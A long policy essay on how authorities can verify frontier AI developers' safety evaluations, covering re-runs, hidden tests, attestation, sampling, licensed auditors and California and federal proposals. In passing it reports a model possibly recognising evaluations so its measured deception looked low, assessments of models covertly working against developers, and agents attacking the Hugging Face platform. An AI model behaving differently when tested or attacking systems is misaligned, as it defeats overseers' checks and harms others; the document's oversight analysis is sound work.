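A hidden test is much less precise, because the two scores come from different questions. With 200 questions in each test and scores of about 54% and 62%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 4.9 percentage points. At the usual 95% level, a difference of up to 9.6 points could be due to chance. An eight-point fault like the one in B's script would produce a difference larger than that only a little more than a third of the time, whereas regrading 20 answers would almost certainly reveal the fault. With 600 questions in each test,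 the margin falls to about 5.6 points. The authority also has to establish that its test is as hard as B's, perhaps by giving both to several older models.

Neither method shows the most a model can do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out capabilities close to what a well-motivated attacker would reach. If B and the authority both prompt the model poorly, they may agree on a score that is far too low.

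### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Even a perfect re-run of an evaluation is of little use if the public gets a different model from the one tested. This can happen without dishonesty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it.

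Substitution also occurs in the market for openly available models, where anyone can run the original for comparison. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The output of 11 was statistically incompatible with the reference weights. A model's name is therefore poor evidence of what is running, though the figure is little guide to how often developers switch their own models, because these services were running someone else's.

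Gao and colleagues compared samples of output, and others have refined the approach. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text that a service returns, provided the auditor has the weights and can run the genuine model. The comparison is harder because honest services choose different system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and different settings for how random the answers are. A dishonest service can also save money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which leaves most answers unchanged.

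*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites Cai and colleagues' finding that software alone cannot reliably detect subtle model substitutions. It adds that a provider can change the configuration behind a model name and still consider it the same model. An authority without access to a developer's weights could still collect reference answers during its evaluation and compare them with the public service's answers every month. A mismatch would justify asking questions but would not prove wrongdoing by the developer.

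Attested computation offers stronger proof. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. Scher and Thiergart explain that the environment computes a hash of the model's weights and code and signs it with a key held in the chip. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights or code change. An inspector can compare the hash from the evaluation with the hash from the deployed service.

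*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a working prototype tested on Llama-3.1. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads its questions, and neither sees the other's secrets. The signed result goes into a public registry. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a lighter version, in which the provider saves and hashes intermediate values as the model answers. The client later recomputes a few chosen blocks in trusted hardware and checks for mismatches.

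When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's trusted environment on its H100 chips worked with only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. They thought the problem was mostly solved in principle and that a practical solution was one to four years away. The hardware may well have improved since.

Matching weights also don't guarantee that two systems behave the same way. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, yet GPT-6 Astra refuses far more biology questions. An attestation would therefore have to cover the system prompt, filters and settings as well. Even then, it would prove only which test was run on which system, not whether the test was good.

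### What the authority needs to see

Two published scales help to describe how far a check goes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three access levels, according to what a developer gives an outside evaluator:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can query the model, including versions without safety training and with filters switched off. On the developer's own tests, the evaluator gets little more than assertions.
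- **AL2:** The developer adds fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data), the probabilities behind each word, and a detailed description of its test methods.
- **AL3:** The developer opens up the model's internal workings and hands over full internal reports and transcripts.

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 allows more. In practice, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

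| Check | What the authority needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the score | Saved answers, questions and grading code (AL3 information, no access to the model) | Errors in grading and arithmetic | Missing or invented records |
| Reading transcripts | Full transcripts (AL3 information, no access to the model) | Refusals, crashes, shortcuts, leaked answers | Runs that the developer left out |
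| Re-running the test | The exact model version (AL1), with the harness and settings (AL2 to AL3 information) | Faults in the original run, a favourable run chosen from several | Faults in the test's design, training on its questions |
| Running a hidden test | The model (AL1), ideally with fine-tuning (AL2) | Models trained on the known questions | Errors of a few points |
| Matching tested and deployed models | Reference answers and the public service, or attested hardware | Substitution and later changes | Whether the test was any good |

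The easiest checks need information that evaluators receive only at the highest level of access, even though they don't require using the model. An authority that asked for "AL1 access" as a modest first step could run its own tests but could not check any figure in a system card against the underlying records. Charnock and colleagues say that companies can mix levels, so an authority could ask for full transcripts alongside basic access to the model. Developers have a fair reason to hesitate, since transcripts of biological tests may contain details about specific pathogens. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting what isn't essential and restricting the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security.

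Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system and takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months on the work, reproduces a sample of the company's internal evaluations, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the audited models match the deployed ones. This can reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it won't reveal sophisticated fraud or problems in the parts nobody sampled.

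AAL-3 adds full access and monitoring over several years, to catch most concealment, and AAL-4 adds attested hardware and unannounced inspections, to catch deception by a determined company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by mid-2026 if the industry invested in it, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027. Most of the checks in the table belong at AAL-2, so an authority that relied on them would assume that developers make mistakes and judge their own work too favorably but don't forge their records.

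Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement about $1 million or more. If five developers each made three releases a year, an AAL-1 engagement for every release would cost $4.5 million to $9 million a year in total, and AAL-2 engagements would cost about $15 million or more. Governments can afford that, but finding enough people who can do the work may be harder.

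### How many results to check

An authority can check a random sample of results instead of all of them. The five developers' 150 results a year come to roughly 40 a quarter. Suppose 4 of those 40 are materially wrong and the authority re-runs 8, chosen at random. The chance that all 8 come from the 36 correct results is C(36,8) / C(40,8), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is about 39%, so the authority has about a 61% chance of catching at least one wrong result. If only one result is wrong, the chance of catching it is 8/40, or 20%.

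These figures hold only if a re-run always exposes an error. If it does so 70% of the time, they drop to about 46% and 14%. Raising them by checking more results is expensive. Even with perfect re-runs, the authority would have to check 21 of the 40 results to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the four errors, and 38 of the 40 if there were only one error.

Sampling works better as a deterrent. A developer that misreports one result every quarter faces a 20% risk of being caught each time, and a 59% risk of being caught at least once over a year. One discovery would presumably also lead the authority to examine everything else from that developer much more closely.

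The authority can make its re-runs more useful by choosing results that are more likely to be wrong, or where an error would matter more. These include scores just below a threshold, results from a new harness, and results from developers that have recently had to correct a score. Suppose ten of the 40 results fit this description, and three of the four errors are among them. If the authority re-runs six of the ten and two of the other 30, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one error, compared with 61% if it picks eight results at random. If there is only one error, with a three-in-four chance of being among the ten, the chance of catching it is 47%, compared with 20% for a random pick.

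How well this plan works depends heavily on whether developers can predict which results will be checked. If a developer knew the criteria and all four errors were among the other 30 results, the plan would have only a 25% chance of catching at least one, far worse than picking at random. An authority should therefore keep a good share of its checks random, even when it thinks it knows where the errors are.

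### Emissions testing and Volkswagen

American car regulation has combined random and targeted checks for years. Manufacturers test their own vehicles and report the results, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests a portion of new cars and trucks in its own laboratory, according to its *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*. In a filing about its paperwork requirements, the EPA puts the share at 10% to 15% of all the tests manufacturers perform.

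According to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a page on the reference site TransportPolicy, the agency has in recent years picked 10% of vehicle groups at random and targeted another 5%. Most of the targeted vehicles use a new technology or design. For others, the reported emissions are very close to the limit, much like an AI model's score of 59% when the threshold is 60%.

When the EPA decides not to re-test a vehicle, the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the manufacturer to repeat the test itself if that vehicle configuration has failed before or if the first result exceeds a percentage of the limit that the agency sets. An AI authority could borrow this rule at almost no cost to itself by making developers repeat any test whose result is within a few points of a threshold.

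The obvious objection is that re-running a test can confirm a false result, as it would have every time with Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the EPA accused the company of installing software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

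This objection is strong against repeating a developer's own test but weak against checking results in general, since an independent measurement under different conditions exposed Volkswagen. Inspectors at the company's laboratory might have found nothing wrong. For AI, the authority should therefore keep some of its tests hidden and make those tests resemble ordinary use.

AI may also make the problem worse, because a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of deception might have been low partly because it recognised that it was being evaluated. If a model recognises tests, the developer's test and the authority's re-run would give the same reassuring score. Checks after release can help. The EPA also tests used vehicles, usually between one and seven years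 old, and an AI authority could examine how a model behaves with real users.

### Testing by governments

China has gone furthest in attaching pass marks to a government process. Its national standard for generative AI services, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing of services that could shape public opinion. At least 90% of a sample of the model's output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, this test uses 1,000 questions, and in a separate test the service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should not answer.

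A sample of 1,000 is large enough to be informative, because a service whose true rate was 88% would reach 90% only about 3% of the time. The standard applies to providers and also serves as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators, so a regulator could repeat a provider's test by the same method. But one of its suggested training measures is to build a bank of test questions, optimise the model with it, and then re-test. This may make the model good at those questions but not much safer on others, so a regulator would learn more from questions the provider has never seen.

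The Chinese tests mainly concern what a service says to the public, so a model could pass them all and still be able to help someone make a weapon. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also write that competition between Chinese developers makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

The EU does not routinely test models, but it has a legal power to do so that most governments lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined. The power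 is most useful as a threat, because a developer that might have to give access to its model has more reason to report its results accurately. It does little to catch honest mistakes, because nobody would think to investigate them.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models before release, in cooperation with the companies. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing. The first is light automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying jump in capability, the institute spends another week or two on more tailored work, including some expert testing. The most serious cases get several weeks of intensive expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people. This is risk-based selection within a single model, and it has the same general weakness, because if the light tests miss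 a capability, the institute doesn't go on to the deeper ones. The institute says that how reliably one tier guides the next is an open scientific question.

The AI Security Institute also wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but it listed verifying companies' claims among the benefits of its work. These positions are consistent because an authority can confirm that a model scored 54% without knowing whether the model is safe.

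The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

### A deadline that lets the model ship

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models before release by agreement with developers. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress make this compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI has the expertise and staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal line by line. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

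Khan's main criticism is that the requirement constrains companies least when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and she expects the cost of experts, whom the companies can pay more, to limit CAISI more than computing power. Since CAISI could not stop a release, the evaluation would work mostly through publicity and the threat of liability. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but not for the most catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a disaster. Anthropic's competing proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

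OpenAI's side has some merit. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay every release indefinitely, even of harmless models. Khan herself acknowledges a legitimate value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

But a missed deadline is a bad way to decide which models go untested. An authority that can check only some results can choose which ones, partly at random and partly by risk. If CAISI could complete ten evaluations a year and developers submitted fifteen models, five would be released without a finished evaluation, and developers could influence which five by submitting their models in a busy month. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension. The extension might be modelled on the British tiers. CAISI could guarantee a light evaluation of every model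 within two weeks, and be entitled to several more weeks only if that evaluation found something alarming.

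## The case for licensed outside evaluators

An authority can certify B's evaluation programme and re-run some of its tests, but B still produces the score that determines how it may release its model. A more thorough reform would have licensed outsiders run the evaluations instead. The authority would grant and revoke their licences.

The argument starts with B's interest in a score below the line. This interest can affect the result even if nobody lies, because B's staff decide how many attempts to allow, how to count refusals and when to stop improving the prompts. They will probably check the grading script for errors if the score is 62%, but may not if it is 54%. An outsider with no stake in the release has less reason to treat the two scores differently.

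California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the state's two new laws on AI auditors, says that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Developers partly agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. It is less clear whether an outsider that the developer selects and pays is independent enough.

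### Auditors who want to be invited back

Suppose B hires an auditor to run the test. The auditor has no shares in B, and its fee doesn't depend on the score, much as Illinois will require of its auditors. But B can still hire a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough engagement costs about $1 million, so a developer that releases three models a year is worth about $3 million a year to its regular auditor.

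Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Even when no fee is involved, an organisation that studies frontier models needs access to them to do its work.

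Developers can also control what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the public write-up. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers still can't tell whether the review changed anything.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors test a model whose long-run score is 60%, and differences in their methods spread their scores around 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations below 60%, or roughly 55%. A developer that has learned whose methods tend to produce low scores can hire that auditor every time and stay below a safety threshold that a score of 60% would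 exceed.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has also endorsed the idea.

### A field experiment on auditors in Gujarat

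The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, involving 473 plants. The experiment put 233 randomly chosen plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

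The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of the audited plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants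 under the old one, and the plants that had been polluting most made the largest cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The back-checks are equivalent to an AI authority re-running evaluators' tests, so an authority that assigned evaluators at random but never repeated their tests would be copying only part of what worked. An authority that licensed outside evaluators would therefore still need to re-run tests.

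A back-check that disagrees with the original is also harder to interpret for an AI model than for a factory. Two engineers who measure the dust in a chimney by an established method should get about the same answer, but evaluators of AI models agree less on method. The AI market is also tiny. If an authority picked one of four evaluators at random for each of a developer's three releases a year, each evaluator would have a 58% chance of working with that developer within the year. The developer could no longer withhold the next assignment, but an evaluator might still want the developer's cooperation.

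### Four designs

Proposals for outside evaluation differ in how much control over these decisions they take from the developer. The table lists California's two laws separately, although they belong to one design.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's registry (AB 1405) | State law, for independence and reporting; the auditor's own written procedure, for methods | The company | The company | The state's Government Operations Agency |
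| California's independent verification organisations (SB 813) | The same agency, through its criteria for designation | The company | The company | The agency |
| National clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, through accreditation | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through pooled fees | Presumably the clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Supervised industry body | The body, with a federal agency's approval | Nobody; the body's own staff do the work | Computing providers, through a levy | The agency can sanction the body |
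| Evaluators embedded by contract | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | The developer | The developer supplies at least the access and computing power | There is no licence; the developer can decline to renew |

The clearinghouse and the industry body make the biggest changes by the standard of the Gujarat experiment. California's laws and the embedded evaluators do not change who chooses the evaluator.

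### California's registry and its verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California to be registered from 1 January 2029, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous could fall outside this definition if no state law requires the test.

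A registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. It may not audit its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. It also may not take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register. To register, an auditor describes its services and procedures and lists any certifications it holds, but it doesn't have to pass a test of skill. Registration therefore lets the state punish bad conduct, but it is little evidence of competence.

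SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier for that purpose. An auditor that wants to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) must show the agency that it can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods. Once designated, it reports each year on its methods, changes in its governance, and any funding that could affect its independence. The law also lets companies reuse some earlier audits.

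Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. SB 813 offers a modest incentive, because an audit under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered a much stronger incentive by creating a presumption that a developer took reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model. Plaintiffs could have rebutted the presumption, but it would still have been valuable enough to give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final wording reduces that danger, but it also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

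SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the IVO scheme, and Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September, brought the deadline for the criteria forward to 1 May 2027. It is unclear when the auditor registry will open, because Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. December seems more likely, since the list gives the registry and the IVO criteria separate dates, but this needs to be checked against the order itself.

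The same order also directed the agency to consider requiring frontier developers to host an IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). The resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes compulsory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

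Three of the recommendations directly concern auditors' independence. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer hired them. CalMatters also reports a proposed surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

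Having the state assign auditors would bring California much closer to the system that worked in Gujarat, but the report recommends only that the state consider it. The surcharge is less attractive because it would give developers with any say in an evaluation's depth another reason to prefer a shallow one. At 10%, it would add $100,000 to the price of a $1 million evaluation but only $30,000 to that of a $300,000 one. The legislature returns on 7 December. In a written statement, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with it on incident reporting and shutdown authority, neither of which depends on licensing auditors.

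### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse whose central role is to assign auditors to evaluations. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from developers. B would still pay for its evaluation indirectly, but it could neither choose the evaluator nor reward it with another contract.

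Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public oversight to a government agency that does all the testing. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. A network of accredited firms would have some protection from that influence. However, the clearinghouse would decide which firms are accredited and which get the work, and if it were politically motivated, it could favour compliant auditors in both decisions.

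The fee structure is opt-in, which makes the plan easier to start, but a developer that expects a bad evaluation has the most reason to stay out. Without outside pressure, the clearinghouse would mostly test the developers that worry people least. Congress could apply that pressure by making participation a condition of releasing the most capable models, or insurers and government buyers could insist on it.

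### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers must join it, the industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Google has proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another version. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out how such a body could avoid being controlled by the companies it regulates.

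Under Thomas's plan, the body's own staff would test models and audit developers' practices. Models would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before being deployed, even internally. Developers would elect some board members, but independent members would outnumber those members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants to fund the body through a levy on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

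The supervising agency would approve the body's rules. It could also ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat would keep the body from stopping at a minimal set of rules, since developers would rather draft the rules themselves.

Thomas also suggests that the body could license evaluators inside companies, by requiring the safety officers who sign off on developers' evaluations to hold a licence from it. An officer could lose the licence for approving a misleading result. If she lost her job for refusing to approve one, she would still have a qualification that other employers recognised. This would give in-house evaluators some protection from commercial pressure without moving all the work to outside evaluators. An authority that relied on programme certification could adopt the same requirement.

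The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that such a body would stay private except in name. It points to securities regulation. In 1934, Congress gave stock exchanges wide discretion and the SEC a secondary role. After the exchanges' performance disappointed, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency has shaped private regulators' rules and decisions ever since.

Constitutional law supports the same conclusion. Congress generally can't give a private body coercive power without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have comparable power and would presumably need comparable supervision. But the approvals and appeals needed to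 make it lawful would also make it slower, and speed was one of the main reasons for creating a private body.

The Cato Institute instead proposes chartering several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in the field. A body for biological risks, for example, might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies would test and audit, but a federal agency would either make any decision to suspend a model or punish a developer, or review it before it took effect.

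Both proposals would let private experts run evaluations, but they differ more on enforcement. The constitutional difficulty arises mostly when the same experts can also block a release. The Cato Institute would separate those roles, which would also put less pressure on evaluators over their findings, because they wouldn't decide the penalty. Its reliance on competition is more troubling, because developers that could choose among competing bodies could shop for lenient ones, a danger the institute acknowledges. A common minimum standard would help, but assigning evaluators to developers would help more. A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached OpenAI's thresholds in both cybersecurity and biology, would also need at least two bodies to evaluate it.

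### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The remaining design, which needs no law, is for a developer to invite outside researchers to work inside the company under a contract, with more access than an ordinary tester gets. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to host such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access".

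On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. A company that appointed a weak auditor might face criticism, but it would not lose a licence.

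ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The terms vary a good deal, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of them at length.

Transluce's work is the most relevant to developer-run evaluations because it will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations. These test whether a model behaves as its makers intend after the later stages of training. OpenAI will provide selected models, the evaluations and their results, its written safety arguments, and access to researchers who can explain them. The review of coverage is particularly useful because it could identify missing tests, which re-running existing tests can't do.

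The review lasts six weeks and covers only alignment, so it doesn't extend to the biological and cybersecurity tests behind OpenAI's High and Critical classifications. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the review with about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how the results affect decisions to release a model. Until then, Transluce could find that a test is poor without learning whether OpenAI had relied on it.

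Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed only provisionally on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

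Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. If OpenAI controls the work, it would probably count as a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a licensing authority would want to know about such talks before it approved an evaluator.

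### The argument over access and the dismissed staff

Critics say these agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

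Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had asked for outside groups to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff.

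OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of the publication terms are also better than the criticism suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from employees in conversation and can't establish it independently, it may publish that information only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Readers of METR's June post had no comparable way to see what the review had removed.

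The dispute intensified because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers between Altman's promise and the agreements. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

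The researchers themselves object to the agreements. Korbak says OpenAI is quietly abandoning the promise of employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since OpenAI could have had proper grounds to dismiss the three and still have offered its assessors too little. For the design of an evaluation system, the important question is how the dismissals look to the remaining employees. Someone who might tell an assessor about a flawed test now has to guess which disclosures could get them fired. A law could remove the guesswork by listing what employees may tell a licensed evaluator. California's November report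 proposes a step in this direction, which is to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

### Expertise, secrecy, cost and capture

The most practical objection to licensing is that too few people can do the work. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million, as much as CAISI's whole annual budget under the draft House bill. The work also requires other specialists. Guidelines from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, described by Jefferson Public Radio, call for expertise in areas from cybersecurity to mental health.

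The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the shortage of outside evaluators. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had to understand the conduct of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six. They used AI agents to do much of the reading, but one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, described the output as often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. A licence would not have given the team more staff. Supporters of the clearinghouse answer that steady funding would attract new firms. This is plausible, but training them would take time.

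The Next Web (2026) reported that the investigation also used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. If each of 15 releases a year needed as much computing, the total would be $6 million, which a pooled fee could easily cover. The free credits are therefore more of a problem for independence than for cost. A company that supplies the credits can decide how much investigating is possible, even though the investigators spent them on the work and didn't profit from them.

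Another problem is that the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of OpenAI's agents. If the model tends to overlook the same things as related models, the investigators could miss them. An evaluator could also use a rival company's model, but that would mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

Secrecy is a legitimate concern for the public as well as for developers. Transcripts of biological evaluations can contain sensitive details, and every outside organisation that holds model weights is another place from which someone could steal them. Having evaluators work inside the developer's offices reduces the risk of theft, which is the strongest argument for embedding them. A licence could also impose security rules and be revoked if the evaluator breaks them. Neither measure requires the developer to make the final decision on what is secret. An authority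 with cleared staff could examine a disputed redaction and decide whether it protects the public or only the company's reputation.

O'Shaughnessy warns that a company assessed only because the law requires it tends to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements prevent tests done for show. Both can be right, since a law can make a developer hand over a model but can't make its staff volunteer that a test is misleading. This is a reason to keep some voluntary collaborations alongside compulsory evaluation, provided nobody mistakes one for the other.

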